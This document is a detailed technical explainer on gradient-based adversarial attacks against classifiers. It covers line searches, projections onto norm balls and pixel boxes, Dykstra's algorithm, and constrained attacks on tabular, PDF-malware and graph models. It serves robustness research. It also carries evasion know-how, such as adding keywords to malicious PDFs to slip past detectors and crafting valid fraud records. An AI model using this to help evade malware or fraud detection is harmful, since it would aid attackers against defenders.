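In the earlier radius-1 example, the second iteration starts on the edge at (0.832, 0.555). An unscaled step of η = 1 would move the point 4.69 without projection, but after projection it moves only 0.16 along the circle. The linear prediction for this shorter move is a rise of 0.089 and the actual rise is 0.042, so the step passes with c = 0.0001. The predicted rise for the unprojected step would have been about 22.

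*Perron vector optimization applied to search engines* (2011) uses ‖x(η) − x‖²/η instead of g·(x(η) − x). For a convex Φ, the first is at most the second, so the paper's test is at least as easy to pass for the same c. *Retraction-Based Gradient Projection Algorithms on Manifolds* (2026) proves that short enough steps pass the arc test even in curved spaces.

Searching the arc requires one projection per trial. *Inexact gradient projection method with relative error tolerance* (2021) describes an alternative that projects a single step to get a point w and then searches the straight segment from x to w. If Φ is convex, the whole segment lies inside it, so no further projection is needed. However, the segment passes through the interior, and the best points may be on the edge. In the radius-1 example, a very long step projects to (0.925, 0.380). The best point on the segment from x to there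 has A = −5.066, compared with −5.044 for the best point on the arc. A better choice of w would remove this difference, but finding it requires trying several step sizes again.

### SecML's bisection code

Biggio, in *Source code for secml.optim.optimizers.line_search.c_line_search_bisect*, implements bisection for the SecML library along a straight line. The code minimises, so an attacker who wants to raise A gives it −A. Its procedure, in terms of A, is as follows:

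1. Try the first step. If the trial point is outside Φ or has a lower A than the old point, halve the step until neither is true or the step reaches the grid spacing.
2. Double the step until A is falling at the trial point or the point is outside Φ.
3. Bisect between the last two steps, using only multiples of the grid spacing and treating points outside Φ as if A were falling there.
4. Stop when the two ends are neighbours on the grid, when two successive trials differ in A by at most 0.0001, or when the count of doublings and bisections reaches a cap.
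5. Compare the two ends with the old point and return the best feasible one. If neither end improves on the old point, return the old point.

To find the sign of the slope, the code evaluates A again one tenth of a grid spacing further along. According to a comment in the code, the difference between the two values can be as small as 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻¹². Many neural networks compute with about seven significant digits, so such a difference would come out as zero. The code treats zero as a sign that A is still rising, so it tends towards longer steps where A is flat.

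The stopping rule based on successive values can also end the bisection too early, because two trial points on opposite sides of a peak may have nearly equal values even though neither is close to it.

The initial step size also needs some care. Step 1 shortens it only if A is lower than at the old point, so it keeps a step that overshoots the peak but still raises A. In the radius-5 example, an initial step of 4 gives A = −3.08, which is above the starting value of −11, so the code keeps it. Doubling the step gives 8, which is outside the disc, and the code then searches only between 4 and 8. It returns 4, although the peak is at 2.757. Starting with a step equal to the grid spacing avoids this, and Biggio's solver does so by default.

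Near the edge of the ball, searching along a straight line can severely limit how far the attack moves. If moving one grid spacing along the gradient would leave the ball, the solver projects that short step and searches along the straight line from the current point towards the result. In an ℓ2 ball, this line leaves the ball at the projected point, so the attack can move at most one grid spacing per outer iteration, apart from any tolerance in the feasibility check. With the default spacing of 0.001, the second iteration of the radius-1 example could move the point by at most 0.001, while the best step on the arc moves it by 0.11. In an ℓ1 ball, the attack can move further because a straight line can follow the ball's flat faces.

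This search therefore differs from the one in the paper for any attack that takes many of its steps along a curved edge. SecML's changelog begins in August 2019, so the published experiments may have used earlier code that behaved differently.

### Does "bisect-proj" bisect?

SecML has a second line search, named "bisect-proj", which projects each trial point. In version 0.15, it halves the first step if A gets worse, then doubles the step ten times, whatever happens to A, and keeps the best trial. It never bisects an interval, although Biggio describes it in *CLineSearchBisectProj* as a "binary line search including projections". If the user sets a maximum step size, the code also skips the doubling and returns the old point.

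In the radius-5 example with a grid of 0.1, this search tries steps from 0.1 to 102.4. The last five project to the same point on the edge. The best step is 3.2, where A is −1.315. This is somewhat lower than the value bisection reaches, but the search needs only 11 evaluations.

The solver in Biggio's *Source code for secml.optim.optimizers.c_optimizer_pgd_exp* uses this search. It passes the search a limit of 20 iterations, but the doubling loop ignores it. The default first step is 0.001, so ten doublings reach 1.024 at most. In the example, the first outer iteration would stop there with A at −4.99, well short of the peak.

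Away from the edge, the trial points in this search lie on the projection arc, which is closer to the paper's method in that respect. Near the edge, the search replaces the gradient with the direction towards a projected short step, as the other solver does, but it projects every trial point, so it can follow a curved boundary. If an attack has a distance limit but no box limits, a bug can make the code skip the last projection and return a point outside the ball. SecML's evasion attacks avoid this bug by default because they set box limits.

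### The cost of one search

In the radius-5 example with a grid of 0.1, SecML's bisection code evaluates A once for the first step. It then makes five doublings and four bisections, each of which evaluates A once at the trial point and once more for the slope. The whole outer iteration therefore takes 19 evaluations and one gradient. The value at the old point is already known from the previous iteration, or from a single evaluation at the start of the attack.

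SecML's defaults lead to different costs for the same search. The documented defaults of the line search are a grid of 0.0001, a first step of 0.1 and a cap of 20. The solver overrides them with a grid of 0.001, a first step equal to the grid spacing and a cap of 50:

| Settings | Doublings | Bisections | Evaluations of A | Step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, grid 0.1 | 5 | 4 | 19 | 2.8 |
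| Line-search defaults | 5 | 8 | 27 | 2.756 |
| Solver defaults | 12 | 9 | 43 | 2.756 |

The solver's search takes longest because it starts at 0.001 and needs twelve doublings to pass the peak. It uses 21 counted iterations, one more than the paper's cap of 20. With that cap, it would stop at 2.760, and A would be lower by less than 0.00001. For a smooth curve like this one, a cap of 20 gives almost the same result as a cap of 50.

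The cap on iterations limits how many evaluations each line search can take. If SecML's way of counting applies, a cap of 20 allows up to 41 evaluations and a cap of 50 allows up to 101, not including any initial halvings, which the code doesn't count. Demontis and colleagues report that an attack typically needs about a hundred outer iterations, which would mean about 100 gradients and up to 4,100 evaluations at a cap of 20. With a fixed step size, the same number of iterations would take as many gradients but no line-search evaluations.

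How much this matters depends on how much computation a gradient takes. If one gradient takes as much as three evaluations, the 19 evaluations in the worked example add the equivalent of about six gradients to the iteration. A fixed-step attack could take seven steps with the same computation. Biggio, in *Source code for secml.adv.attacks.evasion.c_attack_evasion_pgd_exp*, promotes the doubling-only search as the faster option. A single search is faster, taking 11 evaluations unless the first step needs halving, but its cruder steps may require more outer iterations.

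In a poisoning attack, evaluating A at a new trial point also requires retraining the model. Demontis and Biggio's *Source code for secml.adv.attacks.poisoning.c_attack_poisoning* uses the bisection solver by default and retrains whenever the attack point changes, even for the tiny shift used to measure the slope. The search in the worked example would require 19 training runs.

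## How is a point returned to norm and box limits?

A search along the projection arc projects every trial point, so one attack may need thousands of projections. For the usual limits on images, each projection takes far less computation than running the model. An attacker usually faces two limits at once, the perturbation bound and the range of valid pixel values. Mistakes tend to arise because projecting onto each in turn, even correctly, does not always give the nearest point that satisfies both.

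### What projection guarantees

The Euclidean projection of a point u onto the feasible set Φ is the point of Φ at the smallest straight-line distance from u:

Π(u) = arg min ‖z − u‖₂, over all z ∈ Φ

The projection uses ℓ2 distance to find the nearest point, whichever norm limits the perturbation. An ℓ1 or ℓ∞ bound changes only the shape of Φ. With another distance, there might be many nearest points. For example, under ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any one feature, every point on the right-hand edge of the square [0, 1]² is equally close to (2, 0.5).

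If Φ is nonempty, closed and convex, it has exactly one point nearest to u in straight-line distance. A nearest point exists because a closed set contains its edge. It is unique because a convex set contains the whole segment between any two of its points. If two points of Φ were equally close to u, their midpoint would also be in Φ and would be closer. Sets that aren't convex can have ties. For example, if a feature must be a whole number and u is 0.5, then 0 and 1 are equally close.

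Birgin and Raydan (2005), in *Robust Stopping Criteria for Dykstra's Algorithm*, give the standard test for a projection. A point p of Φ is the projection of u exactly when

(u − p)·(z − p) ≤ 0, for every z in Φ

In other words, no direction from p into the set makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the direction back to u.

It follows that projection never moves two points further apart. Suppose u projects to p and v projects to q. Applying the test to p with z = q, and to q with z = p, gives two inequalities, which add up to

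‖p − q‖² ≤ (u − v)·(p − q)

The right-hand side is at most ‖u − v‖ times ‖p − q‖, so ‖p − q‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖. The current attack point is already in Φ, so projection leaves it unchanged. A gradient step of length 0.1 therefore moves the attack by at most 0.1 after projection.

### Formulas for a single limit

Let x be the original input and v = u − x the proposed change. The nearest points are:

| Limit | Nearest point | Time for d features |
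|---|---|---|
| Box | u, with each feature clipped to its lower and upper limits | proportional to d |
| ℓ∞ ball | x + v, with each vᵢ clipped to between −ε and ε | proportional to d |
| ℓ2 ball | x + εv/‖v‖₂ if ‖v‖₂ exceeds ε, otherwise u | proportional to d |
| ℓ1 ball | x + v, with the size of each vᵢ reduced by θ but not below zero, if ‖v‖₁ exceeds ε; otherwise u | proportional to d log d with sorting |

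Clipping each feature to its limits gives the nearest point in a box, because the squared distance is a sum over features and the box limits each feature separately. An ℓ∞ ball is a box, so clipping also projects onto it. For an ℓ2 ball, the nearest point to a point u outside it lies on the straight line from u to the centre, so the projection shortens the perturbation without changing its direction.

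The ℓ1 formula is called soft-thresholding. Cutting a feature's change a little further adds to the squared distance at a rate proportional to what has already gone from that feature, so the best plan cuts every change by the same amount θ until it reaches zero. Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2008), in *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions*, find θ as follows:

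1. Sort the sizes of the changes from largest to smallest.
2. For each j, add up the j largest sizes, subtract ε and divide by j. Call the result θⱼ.
3. Find the largest j for which the j-th size exceeds θⱼ, and use that θⱼ as θ.

For the change (0.9, −0.5, 0.1) with ε = 0.6, the three candidates for θ are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The second size, 0.5, exceeds 0.4, but the third size, 0.1, does not exceed 0.3, so θ is 0.4 and the projected change is (0.5, −0.1, 0). Scaling all three changes equally, as in the ℓ2 formula, would give (0.36, −0.2, 0.04), which also satisfies the limit but is 0.62 from the proposed change, while the projected change is 0.57 from it. Unlike scaling, soft-thresholding also sets small changes to exactly zero.

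Duchi and colleagues note that several researchers had rediscovered the sorting idea since 1984. Their faster version replaces sorting with a search like the one for a median, which reduces the expected time to be proportional to d. They also give a version for steps that change only k features, which takes time proportional to k log d.

### A ball and a box together

Clipping is still exact for an ℓ∞ ball combined with a box, because their intersection is a smaller box. Each feature must lie between the larger of the two lower limits and the smaller of the two upper limits. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that clipping to the two ranges one after the other gives the same result in either order. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.95, ε is 0.1 and the step takes it to 1.2, both orders return it to 1.

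The order of projection and clipping matters for an ℓ2 ball. Take the box [0, 1]², a ball of radius 0.5 around (0.9, 0.5), and the point (1.9, 0.9). Projecting onto the ball first gives (1.364, 0.686), and clipping then gives (1, 0.686). Clipping first gives (1, 0.9), which is already inside the ball, so projection leaves it unchanged. This is the exact projection onto the intersection of the ball and the box, because no point in the box is closer to (1.9, 0.9). Projecting first gives a point only 0.21 from the center, although 0.5 is allowed, because the projection shrinks the change in both coordinates and clipping then removes most of the remaining horizontal change.

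Clipping first is not always better, as two more points show:

| Point | Ball, then box | Box, then ball | Nearest allowed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.9, 0.9) | (1, 0.686) | (1, 0.9) | (1, 0.9) |
| (0.4, −1.5) | (0.779, 0.015) | (0.546, 0.146) | (0.779, 0.015) |
| (1.9, 1.5) | (1, 0.854) | (0.998, 0.990) | (1, 0.990) |

In the second row, only the ball determines the answer, and clipping first changes the direction of the move for no benefit. In the third row, neither order is exact, although clipping first comes close. Liang and colleagues found that clipping first approximated the answer much better in practice than projecting onto the ball first. AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks for measuring robustness, clipped first in its ℓ2 attack at the time.

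Both orders at least give a point within the limits if the centre of the ball lies in the box. Clipping then never increases the distance from the centre, so it can't push a point out of the ball. Shortening a change moves the point straight towards the centre, so a point already in the box stays there because the box is convex. Neither argument holds if the original input lies outside the box. With the centre at (1.3, 0.5) and the same radius, the point (1.3, 2) ends outside the ball if the change is shortened first, and outside the box if the point is clipped first.

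A successful point found with an inexact projection is therefore still a valid adversarial example, but the attack may miss better ones. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0.4) everywhere and the attack starts at (0.9, 0.5) with η = 1, so its first step leads to (1.9, 0.9). With the exact projection, the attack reaches the best allowed point, (1, 0.990), in two iterations, and A rises by 0.30. If it instead projects onto the ball and then clips to the box, it settles at (1, 0.756) however long it runs, and A rises by only 0.20. Smaller steps reduce this shortfall because they overshoot the box limit by less. With η = 0.1, the same attack settles at (1, 0.965).

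An exact method takes little more work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, first check whether clipping alone brings the point into the ball. If it doesn't, they divide the whole change by 1 + λ and then clip it, choosing λ so that the clipped change has length exactly ε. That length never increases as λ grows, so bisection finds λ without running the model. In the third row of the table, dividing the change (1, 1) by 2.04 gives (0.49, 0.49). Clipping turns this into (0.1, 0.49), whose length is 0.5.

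### Dykstra's algorithm

Some feasible sets combine limits that are simple separately but have no convenient joint formula. One approach is to project onto each set in turn, repeating until the point stops moving. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) notes that these alternating projections converge to a point in both sets, but usually not to the nearest one. In the worked case, they finish after one cycle at (1, 0.686), which satisfies both limits.

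Dykstra's algorithm, published in 1983, corrects this by storing an increment for each set. The increment records how the last projection onto that set moved the point, and it starts at zero. Each visit to a set has three steps:

1. Subtract the set's stored increment from the current point.
2. Project the result onto the set.
3. Store the difference between the points after and before this projection as the new increment.

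For the point (1.9, 0.9), with the ball first, the algorithm goes through these points:

| Cycle | After the ball | After the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.364, 0.686) | (1, 0.686) |
| 2 | (1.323, 0.766) | (1, 0.766) |
| 3 | (1.208, 0.894) | (1, 0.894) |
| 4 | (1.005, 0.9) | (1, 0.9) |

In the first cycle, projecting onto the ball reduces both features because the point is far to the right. The box doesn't allow the point to be that far right anyway, so the reduction in the second feature was unnecessary. Subtracting the ball's increment undoes the reduction, and the next projection onto the ball recalculates how much is needed. By the fourth cycle, projecting onto the ball no longer changes the point.

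The current point always equals the original point plus all the increments. Each projection picks the best increment for one set while the other increments stay fixed. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* describes this as coordinate ascent (improving one block of variables at a time) on a companion problem called the dual. Boyle and Dykstra proved that, for any finite number of closed convex sets with a point in common, the method converges to the nearest point that lies in all of them.

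### When to stop Dykstra's algorithm

Dykstra's algorithm can take many cycles to converge, and a point that has stopped moving may still be far from the answer. Birgin and Raydan demonstrate this in the plane, where one limit requires x₁ + x₂ to be at least 10 and the other is a box with x₁ between 3 and 10 and x₂ between 0 and 4. The nearest allowed point to their starting point, (−49, 50), is (6, 4). The algorithm reaches (3, 4) at the end of the first cycle and returns there at the end of every cycle up to the 32nd. It then moves towards (6, 4), roughly halving the remaining distance in each cycle.

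A program that stops when the point stops moving would return (3, 4), which breaks the first limit because its features add up to only 7. Waiting for several unchanged cycles doesn't help, since a more distant starting point makes the pause longer. *On Dykstra's algorithm* (Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues, 2020) shows that the algorithm can stall for an arbitrarily long time, but also gives conditions under which it finishes in finitely many steps. Even without a stall, the point may not approach the answer steadily, according to *Fast-Forwarding Stalling in Dykstra's Algorithm* (2025).

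Birgin and Raydan instead add up the squared changes in all the increments over one cycle and stop when the total falls below a tolerance. If no increment changes during a cycle, every later cycle will repeat it, so the algorithm has reached the answer. During the long pause in their example, the total stays at 9 from the second cycle to the 32nd. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the rule would stop at cycle 46, about 0.0003 from (6, 4). The check needs only one extra inner product per projection.

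The weaker rule is still in use. According to its documentation, the Python library PyProximal has a Dykstra routine that stops when the solution changes by less than a tolerance (10⁻⁶ by default) or after 1,000 iterations.

In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) used Birgin and Raydan's rule in a poisoning attack on machine unlearning, which removes the influence of some training data without retraining the whole model. The poisoned points make removal trigger full retraining more often. Each projection enforced both a pixel range and a norm ball, usually ℓ1, and ran for at most 50 cycles with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. A projection that stops at the cycle cap may return a point outside the pixel range or the norm ball, so an attacker should check the result.

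The limits also need checking. Marchant and colleagues intend pixel values to range from 0 to 1, but they write this range as an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around zero, which allows values from −1 to 1. The correct ball has radius 0.5 and is centred on 0.5.

### The pixel range in ℓ1 attacks

Ignoring the box when projecting is most harmful under the ℓ1 norm, because ℓ1 bounds are large compared with the range of one pixel. In *Mind the box*, Croce and Hein use an ℓ1 bound of 12 for CIFAR-10 images, whereas the standard bounds are 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. SLIDE and a similar attack by Maini and colleagues still ignored the box when projecting onto the ℓ1 ball, and clipped to it only afterwards.

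In the earlier ℓ1 example, suppose the three pixel values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, so the first can rise by only 0.2. Projecting the change (0.9, −0.5, 0.1) onto the ball gives (0.5, −0.1, 0), and clipping turns that into (0.2, −0.1, 0), which uses only half of the 0.6 budget. The allowed change nearest to the original is (0.2, −0.4, 0), which uses the full budget.

The exact projection subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every change, then caps each change at the distance its pixel can move before reaching its limit. It chooses λ so that the total after capping equals ε, or sets λ to zero if capping alone brings the total within ε. In the example λ is 0.1, whereas the ball alone required a reduction of 0.4. As λ grows, the total falls piecewise linearly, with the slope changing only where a pixel's change drops below its cap or reaches zero. Croce and Hein sort these 2d values of λ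 and go through them in order, which takes time proportional to d log d, as for the plain ball. Wang and colleagues had already derived the same form of the solution and found λ by bisection, but Croce and Hein learned of this only after their paper was accepted at a conference.

Croce and Hein also prove that the clipped result is never further from the original image, in ℓ1 distance, than the exact projection, and is strictly closer under fairly weak conditions. In their simulated attack steps, the gap was widest when a step changed fewer than about 50 values. The exact projection stayed on the surface of the ℓ1 ball, while the clipped result was deep inside it. SLIDE changes 31 values per step on CIFAR-10, so it had difficulty reaching much of the permitted region.

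Because of the box limits, the steepest ℓ1 step changes several values instead of one. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each can move by 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 is enough to change about 24 of them. Croce and Hein calculate the expected number more precisely as about 24.7. Real images don't have evenly spread values, so this is only a guide.

### How much robustness had earlier tests overstated?

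*Mind the box* tests attacks on twelve CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 test images and ε = 12. Eleven of the networks came from earlier work, and Croce and Hein trained the twelfth. Most of the eleven had been trained to resist ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, and three to resist ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. The paper's new attack, ℓ1-APGD, combines the exact projection with an adaptive number of changed values, an automatic step size and a search that begins in larger balls. With 100 iterations each, ℓ1-APGD reduced accuracy by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points more than SLIDE did on eleven of the twelve networks. The exception was a network known for gradient masking, on which a random search did better than either attack.

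For five networks, the original papers had published an accuracy under ℓ1 attack. The table compares those figures with a stronger run of SLIDE, using ten restarts, and with ℓ1-AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that includes two versions of the new one:

| Network | Published accuracy | SLIDE | ℓ1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | 55.0% | 55.1% | 51.9% |
| Maini and colleagues, average method | 54.0% | 52.3% | 46.8% |
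| Maini and colleagues, steepest-descent method | 53.0% | 51.7% | 46.5% |
| Xu and Yang | 59.6% | 13.9% | 7.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | 81.2% | 19.9% | 15.1% |

Every published figure was too high, but ignoring the pixel range can't explain the two largest gaps. SLIDE also ignored it and still brought the last two networks down to 13.9 and 19.9 percent, so their original tests must have been weak for other reasons. The comparison for the last network is also indirect, since Croce and Hein couldn't obtain the original and retrained it from the published code. The three smaller gaps, of about 3 to 7 points, are better evidence of what SLIDE and similar attacks missed.

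Even there, the scores compare whole attacks that differ in several ways. Croce and Hein isolated the effect of the projection by running each attack on two networks with both the exact and the approximate version. The exact projection improved the results in almost every case, by a large amount for ℓ1-APGD but only slightly for SLIDE and the attack by Maini and colleagues. So it helps most when the rest of the attack can use the extra space, and replacing only the projection in an old attack would not have closed the gap with ℓ1-APGD. The exact projection adds very little time. On one network, 100 iterations on 1,000 images took 27 seconds with ℓ1-APGD and 25 with SLIDE.

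The difference was larger in adversarial training, where the attack supplies the training examples. When Croce and Hein trained a network against ten-step SLIDE, it stayed robust to SLIDE, but its accuracy under ℓ1-APGD fell close to zero partway through training. They suspect that SLIDE's examples all changed a similar number of values, so the network became robust only to that pattern. Training with ten steps of ℓ1-APGD prevented this drop. That network classified 60.3 percent of images correctly under ℓ1-AutoAttack, compared with 51.9 percent for the best earlier network. A combination of five other attacks lowered its accuracy to 59.7 percent, perhaps because the network had adapted to the attack used in training.

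These scores reflect the networks and attacks available in 2021. Later ℓ1 results are harder to compare, partly because RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, had leaderboards only for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks when Liang and colleagues wrote in 2023. They ran ℓ1-APGD on two networks trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class set of photographs. One was trained to resist ℓ2 attacks, and the other to resist attacks limited by a measure of visual similarity. Both had 0 percent accuracy under the attack, which counts against an earlier claim that the second kind of training protects against unfamiliar attacks. However, the ℓ1 bound was 1,200, twenty times the bound Croce and Hein had used for ImageNet, and the networks might have kept some accuracy under a smaller one.

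## What if the allowed changes are not a ball or a box?

An attacker can make any pixel of an image brighter or darker, but other kinds of data often allow changes in only one direction. Removing an embedded object from a PDF file can corrupt the file, whereas adding one is easy because the format lets anyone append a new version of the document. Biggio and colleagues built this restriction into their 2013 attack on detectors of malicious PDF files. The features were counts of the keywords that describe a file's objects, so the attack could only increase them.

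### Features that can only increase

With x⁰ for the original file's counts, the feasible set has three conditions:

- No count may fall, so x ≥ x⁰.
- No count may exceed 100.
- The attacker may add at most a fixed number of keywords in total, which the study varied from 0 to 50.

The first two conditions form a box with the original file at one corner, and the third is an ℓ1 bound, so the exact projection for an ℓ1 ball and a box still works. Suppose a gradient step proposes the change (3, −2, 1) and the attacker may add up to two keywords. The exact projection cancels the removal and lowers the other two changes by 1, which gives (2, 0, 0). As with pixel ranges, projecting onto the ball before clipping would waste some of the budget, in this case a quarter, on a removal that the attacker can't make.

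Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious files and 500 harmless ones, and randomly split them five times into equal training and test sets. Each training set contained about 100 different keywords. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of harmless files, then counted the malicious files it missed.

Linear support vector machines missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions, regardless of how strongly they were regularised. The attack succeeded only slightly less often when the attacker instead trained a surrogate on 100 files labelled by querying the target. Support vector machines with curved boundaries took more additions to evade, and the attack stalled on many neural networks.

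A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so the attack keeps adding the keyword that lowers the score most, usually /Linearized, and moves to the next keyword only when the first count reaches 100. Each addition of a given keyword lowers the score by the same amount, so for these linear detectors the attack finds the true worst case within the budget and the count limit. The result also reflects a weak choice of features, since the most frequently added keywords appear mainly in harmless files and are very easy for an attacker to insert.

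### Whole numbers, yes-or-no features and categories

A file can't contain a keyword 3.2 times, but the classifier's formula can still be evaluated at 3.2. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the count, while the smallest change an attacker can make is 1. Gradient ascent therefore passes through fractional counts, which no file can have, before it reaches a whole number.

Rounding moves a point to the nearest whole numbers, so it is a projection, but onto a set that isn't convex. It can push points apart. For example, 0.49 becomes 0 and 0.51 becomes 1. An attack that rounds after every step returns to its starting point each time if no step changes a feature by as much as 0.5. Rounding only after the last step avoids this but can undo the attack.

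Suppose an attacker may change one of three yes-or-no features, all initially 0, and wants to bring the score f(x) = 0.9 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ below zero. If the features may instead take any values from 0 to 1 with a total of at most 1, gradient steps raise all three equally, because their gradient entries are equal, and lead to (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), where the score is −0.1. Rounding these values gives (0, 0, 0) and returns the score to 0.9, even though (1, 0, 0) is a valid attack with a score of −0.1.

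Biggio and colleagues suggest moving only between possible points. At each step, the attacker can compute one gradient, choose the neighbour whose change aligns best with the desired direction, and check that the objective improves. This avoids trying every neighbour, which would take about 100 evaluations per step in the PDF problem. In the example, this method leads directly to a valid attack.

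A line search can also use a grid of whole numbers. Biggio's bisection solver for SecML accepts integer data with a grid spacing of 1. Under an ℓ1 bound, it changes one feature at a time, so every trial point has whole-number features. Once the attack reaches the surface of the ℓ1 ball, the solver keeps only the signs of the search direction, so the steps are still whole numbers. Steps along an ℓ2 direction can be fractional. For example, a step of length 3 along (0.832, 0.555) adds about 2.5 to one feature and 1.7 to the other.

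Categories need a further rule because models usually receive a category, such as a card type, as a block of features in which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) applied an image attack to such a block in network-traffic data and produced values as high as 247,739. A constrained version of the attack kept the categories valid and took little extra time.

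The nearest valid category to a block z is the one with the largest entry, because the squared distance from z to the block with a 1 in position j is ‖z‖² − 2zⱼ + 1, which is smallest when zⱼ is largest. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on fraud and credit-risk models, applies this rule after every step but also keeps each feature within 0.1 of its original value. A 1 can then fall only to 0.9 and a 0 rise only to 0.1, so the rule always restores the original category. Unless the benchmark rescales these columns, and its description includes no such step, the attack can change only the numerical features.

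### Features linked by a formula

In financial and medical tables, some features determine others. A loan's monthly instalment I follows from the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L·R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1 percent a month has a monthly instalment of about 332. If an attack lowers the instalment without changing the amount, term or interest rate, the record becomes inconsistent and a simple check can reject it.

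Records that satisfy this formula don't form a convex set. Over 36 months, a loan of 10,000 at 1 percent a month has an instalment of about 332, and a loan of 20,000 at 2 percent a month has one of about 785. Halfway between these two records is a loan of 15,000 at 1.5 percent with an instalment of 558, but the formula gives 542. The guarantees for convex projection no longer hold, and a point may have several nearest valid records.

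Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, compared four attacks on two neural networks. One network judged loan requests, with 10 rules linking features, and the other detected botnet traffic, with 360. The attacks started from 4,000 loan requests and 389 botnet records. The table gives the percentage of these for which each attack found a valid record within the distance limit, a record that fooled the network, and a record that did both:

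| Attack | Loans: valid | Loans: fools network | Loans: both | Botnet: valid | Botnet: fools network | Botnet: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0 | 22.20 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| PGD, then repair by a solver | 2.43 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 | 0 | 17.57 | 0 |
| Genetic search | 100 | 99.90 | 97.48 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Repairing the finished attack failed just as rounding did in the example. The solver made every botnet record valid, but the network then classified all of them correctly.

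C-PGD, the gradient attack that the paper proposes, subtracts a penalty from the loss for every broken rule, so the gradient also points towards valid records. If a must not exceed b, the penalty is max(0, a − b). A separate repair step handles rules whose penalties aren't convex. Simonetto and colleagues attribute C-PGD's failure on botnet traffic to the 360 penalties, whose gradients can point in opposing directions. The genetic search starts with copies of the original record, which satisfies every rule, and repeatedly mutates and recombines them without using gradients.

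### Repair after every step

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) improved the gradient attack with CAPGD, which adapts its step size, adds a random starting point and repairs the record after every step. The repair overwrites any feature that an equation determines. If a step lowers the loan of 10,000 to 9,000, the repair sets the instalment to 299. The repair takes almost no computation, but it is not a nearest-point projection, because it changes only the instalment.

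They tested the repair by removing it from the loop. The table shows the accuracy of five loan networks under attack, with invalid records counted as failed attacks:

| Network | No attack | CAPGD without repair at each step | Full CAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 38.3% | 27.1% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| STG | 66.4% | 59.4% | 55.5% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 30.4% | 6.3% |

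Removing the repair made no clear difference on data about phishing addresses or intensive-care patients, presumably because few of their rules are equations.

On botnet traffic, CAPGD did not lower the accuracy of any of the five networks. The genetic search reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1 percent to 0 and VIME's from 95.1 to 40.8 percent. With 1,000 generations instead of 100, it also reduced the accuracy of VIME and RLN to 0. A tester who ran only CAPGD would have judged all three networks fully robust. The paper therefore recommends running CAPGD first, since it takes seconds, and then using the genetic search on the records where CAPGD fails.

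FraudBench compares discarding invalid records after the attack with projecting during it. All versions use ten steps of CAPGD on the same networks. The last one also freezes features that an attacker couldn't control, such as credit-bureau records. The figures are average numbers of valid records that changed the network's prediction, over three runs:

| Data | Discard invalid records afterwards | Project after every step | Project and freeze features |
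|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

An almost empty first column could pass for evidence of robustness, although it mainly reflects an attack that ignored the rules.

Freezing features can't create new adversarial examples, and the published rates imply that about 2,830 predictions changed with or without the freeze. The number rose from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3 because, without the freeze, about 27 percent of those records broke rules that the projection didn't repair. On the online payments, however, freezing features weakened the attack, cutting the changed predictions from about 200 to 4.

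FraudBench also enforces the distance limit before recalculating the instalment, so the new instalment may exceed the limit. Its published algorithm doesn't check the distance again, whereas *Constrained Adaptive Attack* does before counting a success.

Repair at the end can still work if the earlier steps make it easier. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) first runs a version of PGD that respects feature types and changes few features. A solver then adjusts the result to satisfy rules mined from the data, using heuristics to preserve the misclassification. With rules mined by an older method, this version of PGD produced valid adversarial examples 87.6 percent of the time, compared with at most 60.0 percent in earlier work. The mining step has limits, and *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) ruled CaFA out because its own datasets had too many constraints.

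Every such test depends on how complete the list of rules is. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that only 13 covered all three main kinds of rule: which features can change, which values they can take and how they relate. Some published success rates may therefore be based partly on records that couldn't exist.

### Adding and deleting links in a graph

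A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as documents connected by citations, partly from their links. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker who may add or delete a limited number of links. They represent the attack as a vector s with one entry per pair of nodes, where 1 flips the link and 0 leaves it unchanged. A graph of 1,000 nodes has 499,500 entries, which is too many to try every combination. Xu and colleagues therefore let each entry take any value from 0 to 1 and require the entries to sum to at most the budget ε.

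This relaxed set is convex. After a gradient step leads to a point a, the nearest allowed point is

Π(a) = clip(a − μ), with every entry clipped to between 0 and 1

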